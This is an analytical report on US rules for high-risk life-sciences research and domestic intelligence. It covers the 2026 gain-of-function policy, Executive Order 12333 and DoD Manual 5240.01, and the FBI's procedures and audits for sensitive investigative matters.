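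The listed outcomes do little to narrow this scope. "Altering the host range" includes narrowing or shifting it, so a researcher who adapts a human virus to grow in mice, a common step in testing drugs, has altered its host range. The same entry existed in 2012, but it applied to only 15 agents. The new policy relies on the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" to separate dangerous experiments from the rest of microbiology.

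The definition of that phrase is close to circular. It means an event with "a substantially negative outcome" or substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical area. The drafters' examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. They also include information hazards, meaning harm from knowledge itself. They set no threshold in deaths or dollars and don't say how likely the consequences must be, only that the research "could" cause them. Almost any change that makes a respiratory virus spread better could, in principle, cause such a surge in hospital admissions.

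The policy is a little more exact about likelihood. Research "has the potential" to produce an outcome if it meets the 2024 policy's test of a "non-trivial likelihood". But the policy prohibits research that has a "substantial risk" of achieving an outcome, and it doesn't define "substantial".

Two virologists could agree that an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible and still classify it differently. One might call that chance non-trivial, which sends the project to review, while the other might call it substantial, which ends the project. The 2012 rules also called for forecasts, but an investigator who overestimated the risk usually faced a delay and some extra paperwork.

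Some of the drafting is confusing. Investigators must halt funded work if it "has the potential to meet the definition of potential DGOF research", which puts one possibility on top of another. The definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans that would allow DGOF "or potential DGOF research", although the policy's main table allows potential DGOF research after review. The drafters may have meant that review should show a suspicious-looking project to be harmless, but that isn't quite what they wrote.

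ASPR, the government's preparedness office, defends the change on a web page that shares the policy's title, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. ASPR says the new policy turns several "complex and subjective" ones into a single, clear standard. One policy is easier to find and follow than four, but the drafters removed the agent condition, which was the least subjective part of the old rules.

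### Attestation, review and audit

The procedure is better than the definitions in one respect, because it requires a written decision on every proposal, even for agents the old lists never named. Every investigator who applies for federal life-sciences money must decide whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF research and confirm the answer in writing, even if it is no. The institution must attest that the investigator classified the proposal correctly, and a designated official certifies the application under penalty of law.

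If the investigator thinks that a proposal may fall into either category, the process runs as follows:

1. The investigator and an institutional review entity, with at least five expert members and no conflicts of interest, carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal.
2. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they prepare a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiment where necessary to keep it out of the prohibited category.
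3. A single review body for the whole government examines the documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable.
4. If the agency funds the work, the institution checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan.

The central body, officially called the independent third-party review body, will be more independent than the earlier arrangement, in which each agency decided which of its own projects deserved a closer look. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report publicly on its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set it up and make the funding decisions, and government officials may sit on it. Reason argued in 2025 that oversight truly separate from the funding department would need an act of Congress. A report by GAO, Congress's audit office, notes two bills introduced in March 2025 that would create an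 independent board with the power to approve such funding.

The agencies must also look for projects that investigators and institutions failed to identify. The central body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of negative attestations each year. Both "may" and "up to" weaken this provision, because they allow the body to audit none.

Even at the maximum, a random audit is a poor way to catch individual offenders. Suppose, with invented figures, that investigators submit 10,000 negative attestations in a year and 20 are wrong. An audit of 2,500 would include about five of the wrong ones, so auditors would read 500 files for each one they found, even if they recognised every error. They would catch more by concentrating on laboratories that handle dangerous human viruses. But five errors in a random sample of 2,500 would also give a rough estimate of the error rate across the whole system,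 which a targeted audit can't provide and which has been missing since 2012.

An auditor can easily check whether a laboratory holds anthrax, but here the auditor has to decide whether an investigator's forecast was reasonable, and may have to do so after the experiment has shown whether it was right. Unless the guidance tells auditors to judge the forecast by what the investigator knew at the time, researchers who were only unlucky will seem careless.

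### The duty to stop, and the penalties

If an investigator believes at any time that funded work may meet the DGOF definition, they must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Waiting for a confirmed result would breach the rule. If the work only comes to resemble potential DGOF research, the investigator should halt it, carry out a risk-benefit analysis and inform the agency, but the 24-hour limit doesn't apply.

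An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The grounds include deliberately false negative attestations and failure to "recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research", so an honest investigator who misses a surprising result is also at risk.

Agencies must also state in every award that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That language comes from the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and lets private whistleblowers sue and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false may therefore have a reason to report it. In *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, the lawyer Baer (2026) advises institutions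 to treat each classification as a formal compliance decision and keep documents that support it.

An investigator with a borderline project has reason to answer no, because a yes brings months of review and perhaps a ban. The institution has reason to answer yes, or to discourage the proposal altogether, because it shares the penalty and gains little from any single grant. The compliance office will probably win many of these disagreements. That should reduce missed cases, but it should also keep some harmless projects from being submitted, and nobody counts those.

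Privately funded research remains a gap in the system, though a smaller one than before. Institutions that receive any federal life-sciences funding must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research funded by others and report it to their main funding agency once a year. They are "strongly encouraged" to stop research that would be prohibited with federal funding. Boston University would have had to report its coronavirus experiment if it judged that the definition applied, but it could still have paid for the work. The Canadian horsepox project would still fall outside the policy. The drafters acknowledge that prohibiting such research regardless of who pays would require new legislation.

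### Work done only on a computer

The policy mostly does not restrict computational research. The ban allows a scientist to build a model of a virus, or use software to design a new one, unless an entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism in a laboratory.

There is a practical case for drawing the line there, since a design can't infect anyone and a ban on designing would cover a great deal of vaccine and drug research. But the drafters also count information hazards among the harmful consequences, and a working design for a more transmissible virus is clearly one. A federally funded group could produce such a design, publish it and leave the laboratory step to someone the policy doesn't cover.

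According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives that group no power to add an entry.

### Criticisms and replies

Scientists disagree about the policy's purpose and its wording. On the purpose, Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious-disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, and that researchers, institutions and funders should all be accountable for identifying them.

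In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson thinks the critics confuse studying dangerous viruses that exist in nature with enhancing viruses in the laboratory. He says scientists must study the natural ones, and points out that earlier work on the Andes hantavirus helped them reassure the public when the virus broke out on a cruise ship. He challenges the critics to name one case where dangerous gain-of-function research, as opposed to the ordinary kind, helped to develop a diagnostic, drug or vaccine.

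He is right that the policy leaves most study of natural viruses alone. His challenge is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as "dangerous." Drug developers routinely grow a virus in the presence of a new antiviral to see which mutations let it escape. This makes the virus resistant to a useful treatment, which is the third outcome on the list. Most people would call this ordinary work, but under the policy it is ordinary only if the resistant virus couldn't cause significant negative societal consequences, and two reviewers may disagree about that for influenza.

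People can object to the wording without wanting more gain-of-function research. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, notes that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague language will complicate the rules. Biosafety staff made nearly the same complaint about the 2024 policy, although that policy still named many of its agents.

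Supporters can reply that definitions in a government-wide policy always need guidance, and that the agencies have yet to write it. Good guidance could give worked examples, set a rough probability for "substantial risk", and exempt common laboratory steps such as adapting viruses to mice. Guidance could also differ between agencies, although the White House must approve every agency's plan. Baer lists open questions, including how to tell DGOF from potential DGOF research, how thoroughly institutions must screen their existing work, and what happens to proposals already submitted.

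### The deadlines

As of 7 October 2026, none of the main deadlines had passed. The agencies must establish the central review body by 18 October. By 17 November, they must issue guidance to institutions, and officials must settle the first list of entities of concern. By 16 January 2027, institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must have a review entity, a designated official and annual training in place.

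That leaves institutions 60 days to set up their procedures after the guidance is due. They may have less, because another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue their own implementing guidance, a period that also ends on 16 January.

In September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed potential DGOF research as paused. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that projects flagged under NIH's June 2025 notice stay suspended until agencies finish the guidance and the review mechanisms. If the agencies meet the November deadline, researchers whose work NIH paused in June 2025 will have waited about 17 months to learn how it is classified, and their projects will then have to undergo review.

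## How US intelligence rules name techniques and protected people

Unlike the life-sciences rules, which mostly govern scientists who mean no harm, the US rules on domestic intelligence exist because officials deliberately spied on people whose politics worried them. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church examined the records of the FBI, the CIA, Army intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters over twenty years. Telegraph companies had secretly given the government millions of private telegrams. The Army had files on about 100,000 Americans. The FBI had investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organization, for more than 25 years, and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he read as an invitation to kill himself.

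The committee also found that presidents of both parties had asked the FBI for information about their critics. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence work, testified that in ten years on a board of senior intelligence officials he never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a plan was lawful. A list of sensitive activities at least prompts someone to ask that question.

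In March 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for the FBI's domestic security investigations. They required agents to have specific facts, not just an unpopular opinion, to open a full investigation. Those facts had to give agents reason to believe that a person or group was, or might be, involved in violence that broke federal law. Presidents Ford and Carter each issued an executive order on the intelligence agencies, and on 4 December 1981 President Reagan replaced Carter's with *Executive Order 12333* (1981), which is still the main order on those agencies.

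The order mostly lists techniques, such as opening mail or searching a house, and sets who may approve each one. The FBI also lists subjects, such as political candidates and newspapers, and requires extra approval for matters involving them, whatever technique agents use.

### The techniques in Executive Order 12333

The order's current text, on the Department of Defense's *Executive Order 12333* page, includes amendments from 2008. Section 2.3 allows an intelligence agency to collect, keep or share information about US persons (roughly, Americans and American organizations) only under written procedures. The head of the agency or its department issues these procedures, and the Attorney General approves them after consulting the Director of National Intelligence.

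Section 2.3 also lists ten types of information that the procedures must allow agencies to collect. These include:

- publicly available information;
- information that the person agreed to give;
- foreign intelligence;
- information needed to protect someone's safety;
- incidentally obtained information that may point to a crime.

Under the life-sciences lists, a scientist could go ahead with an experiment that no entry covered, but an intelligence agency has no authority to collect information about Americans unless it fits one of the ten types. The difference is smaller in practice because several of the types are very broad.

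Section 2.4 requires agencies to use the least intrusive techniques feasible inside the United States or against US persons abroad. They may not use "such techniques as" electronic surveillance, physical searches without consent, mail surveillance, physical surveillance or monitoring devices except under approved procedures. The words "such techniques as" make the list illustrative, so an agency can't avoid the rule simply by inventing a new device.

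The section then sets limits that no procedure can lift. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States, except for training, testing or countering hostile surveillance. Agencies other than the FBI may not search Americans' property in the United States without consent or follow Americans there, with narrow exceptions for military personnel, employees, contractors and job applicants.

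Section 2.5 covers any technique for which the police would need a warrant, without naming specific techniques. It requires the Attorney General to find probable cause, in each case, that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Its scope expands whenever a court decides that the police need a warrant for something new, even if nobody edits the text.

A few activities are banned outright or nearly so. No agency may conduct covert action intended to influence US political processes, public opinion, policies or media. People working for an agency may not join an American organization without telling it about their affiliation, unless approved procedures allow undisclosed participation and the head of the agency finds that participation essential to a lawful purpose. Undisclosed participants may not try to influence the group unless they are acting for the FBI in a lawful investigation, or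 the group consists mainly of foreigners and appears to act for a foreign power.

### Manual 5240.01

Each agency turns the order into its own procedures. Defense Department Manual 5240.01, issued in August 2016, contains procedures for the military's intelligence components, which include the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). It replaced the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Activities of DoD Intelligence Components* (1982), which had replaced a 1979 version. In a fact sheet, the Department of Defense (2016) justified the update by citing decades of change in technology, law and intelligence practice.

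The manual has ten procedures. Procedure 1 contains general rules, and Procedures 2 to 4 govern how components collect, keep and share information about US persons. Each of the other six covers a technique.

| Procedure | Technique | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Electronic surveillance, such as a wiretap | Usually a special court created by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Attorney General can act first in an emergency |
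| 6 | Concealed monitoring: secretly using a device to watch a particular person who has no reasonable expectation of privacy | The head of the component or a delegate, with legal advice |
| 7 | Physical searches without consent | Inside the United States, the component must leave these to the FBI, but a military commander can authorize a search of service members on probable cause that they are agents of a foreign power |
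| 8 | Opening mail, or recording what is on the envelope | Mainly postal law and regulations |
| 9 | Physical surveillance: following or watching a person | The head of the component or a delegate, within the limits of section 2.4 |
| 10 | Undisclosed participation in organizations | The head of the component or a delegate |

A small change in the facts can change who must approve an activity. A hidden camera that records someone on a public street falls under Procedure 6, so the component's own leadership approves it. If the same camera records someone at home, where people can expect privacy, the component will normally need a court order. Lawyers therefore have to categorize the activity before anyone knows who should approve it, and they usually work for the component that wants to carry it out.

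A government document that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained in a lawsuit describes special collection techniques as the area where staff have "the greatest amount of confusion" about what the rules allow. Techdirt's *Executive Order 12333 Documents Redefine 'Collection,' Authorize Majority Of Dragnet Surveillance Programs* (2014) quotes the passage.

### The definitions

Three definitions do as much as the procedures to settle what the manual covers.

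Under the 1982 rules, an agency had collected information only when an employee received it for use in official duties. Electronically acquired data counted only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could intercept and store large amounts of data while collecting very little of it under the rules. Under the stricter 2016 manual, a component collects information when it receives it, whether or not it keeps it. The exceptions include information that only passes through a computer for a moment, information that comes from another intelligence agency, and anything an employee views online without copying, saving or using it. Under that last exception, an analyst could read an American's public posts every morning without collecting them.

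The term **US person** covers citizens, people the agency knows to be permanent residents, associations made up mostly of either, and companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them. Analysts often can't tell who someone is, so under the manual they presume that a person in the United States is a US person and that a person abroad, or whose location is unknown, is a foreigner. Either presumption holds until specific information shows otherwise. The rules therefore allow an analyst who doesn't know that a student in Berlin is American to treat the student as a foreigner, without the protections for US persons.

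**Publicly available** information includes published or broadcast material, whatever a casual observer could see or hear, and information the public can get online or on request. It also includes information "available to the public by subscription or purchase", a phrase that was probably harmless when it meant newspapers and trade directories.

### Buying data about Americans

Companies sell phone location records that they gather from ordinary apps. In January 2021 the DIA told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data. The data covered both American and foreign phones, so the agency put the American records in a separate database. Staff needed permission from the agency's lawyers, compliance office and senior leaders to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden published in January 2024, the NSA's director confirmed that the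 agency bought records of internet traffic, including traffic entirely within the United States.

None of the six technique procedures clearly covers these purchases. The agency doesn't search a house or open mail, and it doesn't intercept anything, because an app already recorded the locations with the user's nominal consent. Concealed monitoring is aimed at particular people, but the purchase covers everyone in the dataset. Physical surveillance means watching people as they move, while these records describe past movements.

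Section 2.5 might have closed the gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. But the DIA told Wyden that it didn't read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it could buy. The agency may be right about the law, since the case was about forcing a company to hand over records rather than buying them, but the distinction doesn't help the people whose movements are recorded.

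Buying location history still counts as collection under Procedure 2, but the procedure is easy to satisfy because the information is arguably "publicly available". Under the manual's rule on intrusiveness, a component should try public sources and consent first, then cooperating sources, and only later the techniques that need a warrant or the Attorney General's approval. Buying the location history of thousands of people therefore ranks as less intrusive than asking an informant about one of them.

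One clause in the manual could slow a large data purchase. It requires a component to consider whether the volume and sensitivity of the information about Americans, or the intrusiveness of the method, create "special circumstances". If they do, the component's head or a delegate must decide whether to go ahead and whether to add safeguards. The clause works like a residual clause and was a good idea, but the component that wants the data decides whether the circumstances are special.

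The FBI lists purchased services as an ordinary method. According to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), staff may use any online service the bureau has obtained "by subscription or purchase" when they assess a possible threat. They may do so even before formally opening the assessment, if they have an authorized purpose.

In May 2024, the Director of National Intelligence issued a framework that requires extra safeguards for sensitive commercial data but not a warrant. The month before, the House had passed a bill that would have made agencies get a court order instead of buying such data, but the Senate never passed it.

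### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The official texts have barely changed. In July 2026, the *DoW Issuances* list from the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since September 2025) still gave the manual's date as 8 August 2016, with no amendment. The classified annex on intercepted communications dates from January 2021. The parent directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5240.01* (2024), requires intelligence work to comply with the order and the manual. The published text of the order still has its 2008 wording.

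In September 2025 President Trump changed what he asked the agencies to do by signing NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organized political violence. *Executive Order 12333*, an opinion piece by the Steady State, a group of former national security officials, objects that the memorandum treats hostility towards people with traditional American views as a sign that someone may warrant investigation. The piece argues that the executive order itself is what prevents a president who thinks this way from turning the intelligence agencies on Americans.

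That is probably right about the CIA and the NSA, because section 2.4 restricts what they can do inside the country. It is less convincing about the FBI, because under section 2.2 nothing in the order interferes with authorized law enforcement, and most of the limits in section 2.4 exempt the bureau by name. An FBI investigation of an American protest group depends mainly on the Attorney General's guidelines and the bureau's own list of sensitive subjects.

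### The FBI's list of subjects

The current guidelines date from September 2008. Levi's guidelines required specific facts before a full investigation. The 2008 version created a lower tier, the assessment, which needs an authorized purpose and a clear objective but "no particular factual predication". The FBI's internal manual, the *Domestic Investigations and Operations Guide*, gives examples of when agents may open one. If a marina owner reports that five Middle Eastern men have rented a boat and asked for charts, agents should not open an assessment without more information. If the men also asked him to mark military bases and nuclear power plants on the charts, an assessment may be appropriate.

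An assessment can't rest solely on someone's religion, ethnicity or political speech. Beyond that ban, the guide singles out sensitive investigative matters (SIMs). The January 2024 edition, as GAO describes it, defines a SIM as a matter involving the activities of:

- a domestic public official or political candidate, where the matter involves corruption or a threat to national security;
- a religious or domestic political organization, or an individual prominent in one;
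- the news media;
- a college or university in the United States, under what the guide calls an "academic nexus";
- anyone else, if the official who authorizes the assessment judges that FBI headquarters and the Justice Department should know about the matter.

The academic entry covers faculty members and administrators only when the matter relates to their jobs, and student groups only when the college recognizes them. It doesn't cover individual students or think tank researchers. An ordinary member of a political party doesn't count as "prominent," because the guide uses that word only for people with formal or informal leadership and influence over how the organization runs.

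Under the guide, agents who doubt whether someone is prominent in a political organization should treat the person as prominent, and agents who doubt whether a person or outlet belongs to the news media should treat it as news media. Someone who only posts opinions on a blog or social network isn't news media, unless they meet the definition in another way. A false alarm leads only to a lawyer's review and a senior signature, while a missed case could mean that agents investigate a newspaper without their superiors knowing. However, these rules only help when an agent notices the doubt.

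The phrase "involving the activities of" limits every entry. According to the guide, it refers to the behaviour of the subject or target of the assessment. An assessment of a death threat against a senator isn't a SIM, because the senator's activities aren't under assessment. Without this limit, the FBI would need special approval to protect politicians. But the limit also reduces protection for people who aren't suspects. If agents are trying to find out which official leaked a document, the official is the subject, and the reporter who received it may be only a source of evidence.

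The last entry is a catch-all. The guide leaves its use to the authorizing official's discretion, so it doesn't require anyone to report anything, but a cautious supervisor can use it to send an awkward case upwards when no other entry fits.

### Who approves a SIM

The level of approval depends on who the subject is, where the assessment starts, and which type it is. The FBI usually opens Type I/II assessments in response to tips. It uses Type III assessments to examine broader threats it has identified itself. In each case, a lawyer reviews a sensitive investigative matter (SIM) before an executive approves it.

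| Subject and type | Opened by a field office | Opened by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Any SIM, Type III | Head of the field office | Section chief |
| Any SIM, Type I/II | Head of the field office | Deputy Director |
| Illegal foreign money in a presidential or congressional campaign, Type I/II | Assistant director | Operations director |
| Declared congressional candidate or campaign, Type I/II | Operations director | Deputy Director |
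| Presidential or vice-presidential candidate, presidential campaign, or its senior staff, Type I/II | Deputy Director | Deputy Director |

(The FBI calls some of these officials executive assistant directors until Congress approves a change of title.)

In the table, a headquarters assessment that starts with a tip about one pastor needs approval from the Deputy Director, the bureau's second most senior official. Oddly, a broad assessment of a threat involving many churches needs only a section chief's approval if headquarters opens it as Type III. The drafters may have had reasons for this, but the broad assessment seems more like what the Church Committee found.

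Most SIM assessments need approval before they start, but a field office following up a tip has up to five business days to get approval after deciding the matter is sensitive. Staff can run searches while approval is pending, which makes sense when the tip describes an imminent attack.

The same five-day limit applies when an ordinary assessment turns out to involve a SIM. If agents looking into threats from an anonymous account learn in the third week that a city councillor runs it, they must get the legal review and approval as soon as practicable, and within five business days. For candidates and campaigns, staff must start seeking approval within that period. The period starts when the FBI determines that the matter is sensitive, which may be later than when an agent first had reason to suspect it. Supervisors review tip-based assessments every 30 days and the broader ones every 90,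 so a sensitive matter that nobody recognizes could run for weeks before a second person looks at it. Nobody knows how often staff miss these steps because, as GAO found, the FBI relies on them to report their own breaches, and the Justice Department audits only a sample of national security assessments at each field office about every four years.

Reviewers weigh the seriousness of the threat, the value of the information, the chance of success, the risk to civil liberties and public confidence if the assessment becomes known, and the danger of not acting. These factors are reasonable, but GAO's list doesn't include the requester's motive or whether the result would help somebody in power, which were the problems before 1975.

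These rules cover assessments only. When a field office opens a preliminary or full investigation of a sensitive matter, the Attorney General's guidelines require it to notify headquarters and a federal prosecutor or other Justice Department official within 30 days. The FBI also has a similar list for database searches, called sensitive queries, which need their own approvals.

### Who can rewrite the rules

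Everyone who approves an assessment in the table works for the FBI, and the executive branch sets the rules they apply. The FBI can revise its guide, and the Attorney General can replace the guidelines.

Changing the procedures under Executive Order 12333 involves more people. An agency head needs the Attorney General's approval and must consult the Director of National Intelligence. An Attorney General who refuses must give reasons, and a dispute over policy goes to the National Security Council. New procedures must be available to the House and Senate intelligence committees, but neither committee can veto them.

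The president can change the order itself. When President Bush amended it in 2008, the ACLU argued that the new version weakened protections against domestic spying, and members of Congress complained that the White House had left them out (Aftergood, 2008, *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities*). The changes took effect anyway. The president may not even need to publish an amendment. A Justice Department legal opinion, part of which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed in December 2007, held that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it. The ACLU has also complained that the executive branch both issues the order and carries it out, with essentially no oversight from Congress or the courts (The Intercept, 2014). This is slightly overstated, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers some of the same techniques and only Congress can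 repeal it.

Rules of this kind can change quickly, as the Justice Department's policy on the news media has. The policy governs when prosecutors may use subpoenas, court orders and warrants to get information from or about journalists. It covers reporters who are only sources of evidence, whom the FBI's list may not cover.

In 2021 the public learned that the Justice Department had secretly obtained the phone records of reporters at the *Washington Post*, CNN and the *New York Times* during President Trump's first term, to find out who had leaked to them. That July, Attorney General Merrick Garland issued a memo prohibiting prosecutors from using such tools against journalists for their newsgathering, with a few exceptions, including one for preventing an imminent risk of death. In October 2022 he turned the memo into a federal regulation, which seemed more durable than a memo.

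The regulation lasted two and a half years. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's policy, and a replacement regulation took effect in May without a public comment period. Prosecutors may again seek reporters' records and testimony in leak cases, though Bondi kept several conditions, including senior approval, and described these tools as a last resort. In under four years, seeking this material went from needing approval to being almost entirely forbidden and back to needing approval, and one official made the decision each time.

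In January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and computers. The agents were investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified material, and the *Post* reported that they told Natanson she was not the focus. Garland's regulation would have allowed a search for a reporter's newsgathering material only under one of its exceptions.

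Congress could write the policy into law. The House passed a bill in January 2024 that would have done this for most of these limits, but the Senate never passed it. The next attorney general can therefore replace Bondi's rule as easily as Bondi replaced Garland's.

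## What audits of the FBI found

Auditors of the FBI's sensitive investigative matters (SIMs) have often found signatures missing. Nobody seems to have studied whether agents recognize these matters as sensitive, although the rest of the procedure depends on their doing so.

### Missing signatures

In 2019 the FBI's own auditors reviewed 353 sensitive investigative matters (SIMs), covering January 2018 to June 2019, and counted 747 compliance errors, slightly more than two per matter. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, obtained the audit through a lawsuit, and The Washington Times (2022) reported its findings.

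About 70% of the errors concerned "approvals, notifications, and administrative matters", a category that covers both trivial and serious lapses. Agents failed to get a senior official's approval before starting an investigation, document the legal review that should come first, or tell prosecutors what they were doing. Eddington accepted that some of the errors were bookkeeping mistakes but thought many went well beyond sloppiness.

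The clearest figure is the 39 investigations, about one in nine of the matters reviewed, that the head of a field office never approved. Of these, 35 were full investigations. If an agent tells a prosecutor about a case late, somebody senior in the bureau may still have looked at it, but if the head of the office hasn't approved it, the check that the list exists to provide may not have happened at all.

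The total of 747 errors is harder to interpret. The average could come from two small errors in every file or from a few dozen files with many errors among many clean ones. The auditors reviewed less than half of the bureau's SIMs, and if they chose offices with poor records, the error rate would overstate the problem. They also checked whether agents followed procedure, which doesn't establish whether an investigation was justified. An investigation of a church, for example, could have every signature and still be an abuse. The audit didn't include the number of matters that led to prosecutions or convictions.

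Of the 353 matters, 191 involved public officials. Dozens involved religious organizations or their leaders, and dozens more involved political organizations and individuals. Eleven involved news media and ten involved candidates. The FBI had already classed all 353 as sensitive, so the audit could not reveal cases involving a newspaper or a candidate that agents had handled as routine.

### How rarely the FBI uses the label

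In March 2022 Representatives Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, and Nancy Mace, a Republican, asked GAO to examine assessments, the FBI's lowest tier of inquiry. They were worried about improper monitoring of political and religious activity. GAO finished its report in January 2026 and marked it for official use only, but the Cato Institute published it.

GAO analyzed FBI case data on the roughly 127,000 assessments opened and closed from 2018 to 2024. The FBI had designated about 1,200 of them, just under 1%, as SIMs. Nearly all the assessments were Type I/II, the kind that usually begins with a tip.

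| | All assessments | Designated SIMs |
|---|---|---|
| Type I/II, opened and closed 2018–2024 | About 124,000 | About 1,100 |
| Became investigations | 14% | 48% |
| Of the others, closed within 60 days | 63% | 35% |
| Type III, opened and closed 2018–2024 | About 3,000 | About 100 |
| Became investigations | 6% | 4% |
| Of the others, closed within 180 days | 53% | 32% |

The gap between 48% and 14% may exist partly because lawyers and executives allow only the sensitive assessments that have real evidence behind them. But the FBI can designate an assessment as a SIM at any point, and this could produce much of the gap. Suppose someone tells the FBI that a county official is taking bribes. If agents dismiss the tip after a day of checking records, they may never ask whether the assessment was a SIM. If the tip holds up, they work on it for weeks, a supervisor reads the file, and eventually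 somebody asks. Strong cases would then be more likely to get the label, so labelled cases would often become investigations even if the review never stopped anything.

The kind of case also matters. The entry on public officials, the most common category, covers only corruption or threats to national security, and a tip about a bribe may be better than the average tip. The gap disappears among Type III assessments, although 4% of about 100 is only about four cases.

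The slower closing times are similarly hard to interpret. Review may slow agents down, or sensitive cases may be more complicated, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

### The matters nobody designated

None of these figures show how many assessments should have been SIMs but never received the label. If the FBI designated 1,200, the published data would look the same whether 1,200 or 2,400 qualified.

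Because undesignated assessments far outnumber designated ones, even a low rate of misclassification would mean many missed cases. If, to use an invented figure, one in 200 of the 125,800 undesignated assessments qualified, agents would have missed about 630 cases. That is a third of all the assessments that belonged on the list, even though 99.5% of the decisions not to designate would have been correct.

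The records needed for a proper check already exist. When staff enter an assessment in the FBI's computer systems, they must indicate whether it should be a SIM. A "no" is a kind of negative determination, although it records much less than a written finding with reasons. Auditors could sample the "no" files and compare the names in them with public lists of officials and candidates. Deciding whether someone was "prominent" in a political organization would take longer, because an auditor would have to read the file and find out who the person was.

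GAO describes three kinds of audit and doesn't report that any of them does this. The Justice Department checks whether a sample of assessments had a proper purpose and used permitted methods. FBI inspectors visit each field office every four or five years and review a full year of its assessments, but the factors that officials described to GAO were again purpose and methods. The FBI also audits compliance with particular parts of its internal guide when it thinks the risk is high. Supervisors completed every 30-day review on schedule for about 97% of Type I/II assessments from 2020 to 2024. GAO could probably report this figure confidently because computers can easily measure whether reviews are on time.

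The 2019 audit and the GAO data cannot be read as a trend, because the audit included full and preliminary investigations, while GAO counted only assessments. If 353 matters were less than half of the total, the FBI had more than 700 SIMs to choose from in 2019. GAO's 1,200 designated assessments over seven years average only about 260 per 18 months, so most of the 2019 pool was probably investigations.

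The error counts aren't comparable either. The 2019 auditors went through files and counted every departure from the rules, finding 747 over an 18-month period. GAO's count of about 160 across all assessments in six fiscal years included only substantial errors that staff had reported themselves, so the lower number may not reflect an improvement.

### Errors that staff report about themselves

Officials in the FBI's compliance unit told GAO that self-reports undercount errors, based on a comparison with what auditors found in the same field. The bureau had not looked for a better method when GAO asked, and one official responsible for compliance didn't know of any other method.

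The Justice Department's samples suggest how large the undercount could be. Its reviewers examined 988 tip-based assessments and "information only" incidents (tips that the FBI recorded but decided not to assess) from 2018 to 2024. About 5% lacked a sufficient authorized purpose, and about 7% involved methods that the rules didn't allow. The sample covers only national security matters, so those rates may not hold for all 127,000 assessments. But even if the true rate of improper purpose were a tenth of the sample's, the FBI would have opened more than 600 assessments that it shouldn't have.

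In one field office, reviewers found two assessments based solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or protest, and agents had gone ahead with investigative work in both. Two cases in 988 files is a low rate, but the rules were written to prevent such cases.

Some of the improper work happened below the level where the SIM rules apply. Of the 56 field offices that the Justice Department reviewed from 2021 to 2024, 24 had used a forbidden method at least once on an information-only incident. Most often, agents had interviewed somebody other than the person who sent the tip. An agent who does that hasn't opened an assessment, so the legal review and signature required for a SIM assessment may never happen. The FBI may have good reasons for each interview, and a few questions can prevent an unnecessary case, but an agent could easily use such interviews to avoid review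 of a sensitive subject.

The bureau also uses self-reports to decide which topics to audit. If staff rarely report errors in assessments, assessments look safe and auditors choose other topics. FBI officials said they consider other information too, but they couldn't give GAO documents showing how they had used it for assessments. In 2022 the bureau stopped recording which type of assessment each error concerned, which made patterns harder to find in the data.

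When auditors did find a pattern, other offices often didn't hear about it. In 2023 the Justice Department reviewed 15 field offices and made the same recommendation about improper purpose to eight of them. The FBI didn't send the finding to the other 40 or so offices, saying that the department had not found recurring errors in the past. Justice Department officials agreed that they had seen no meaningful trend, but gave GAO no analysis to support this. The FBI accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, which were to look for tools other than self-reporting, permanently assign someone to follow up on the reviews, and share useful findings between offices.

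### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

Audits have been much more thorough where the FBI's work leaves a computer log. Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the government gets that message too. The FBI receives some of this material and can search it by name, phone number or email address. It calls such a search a query.

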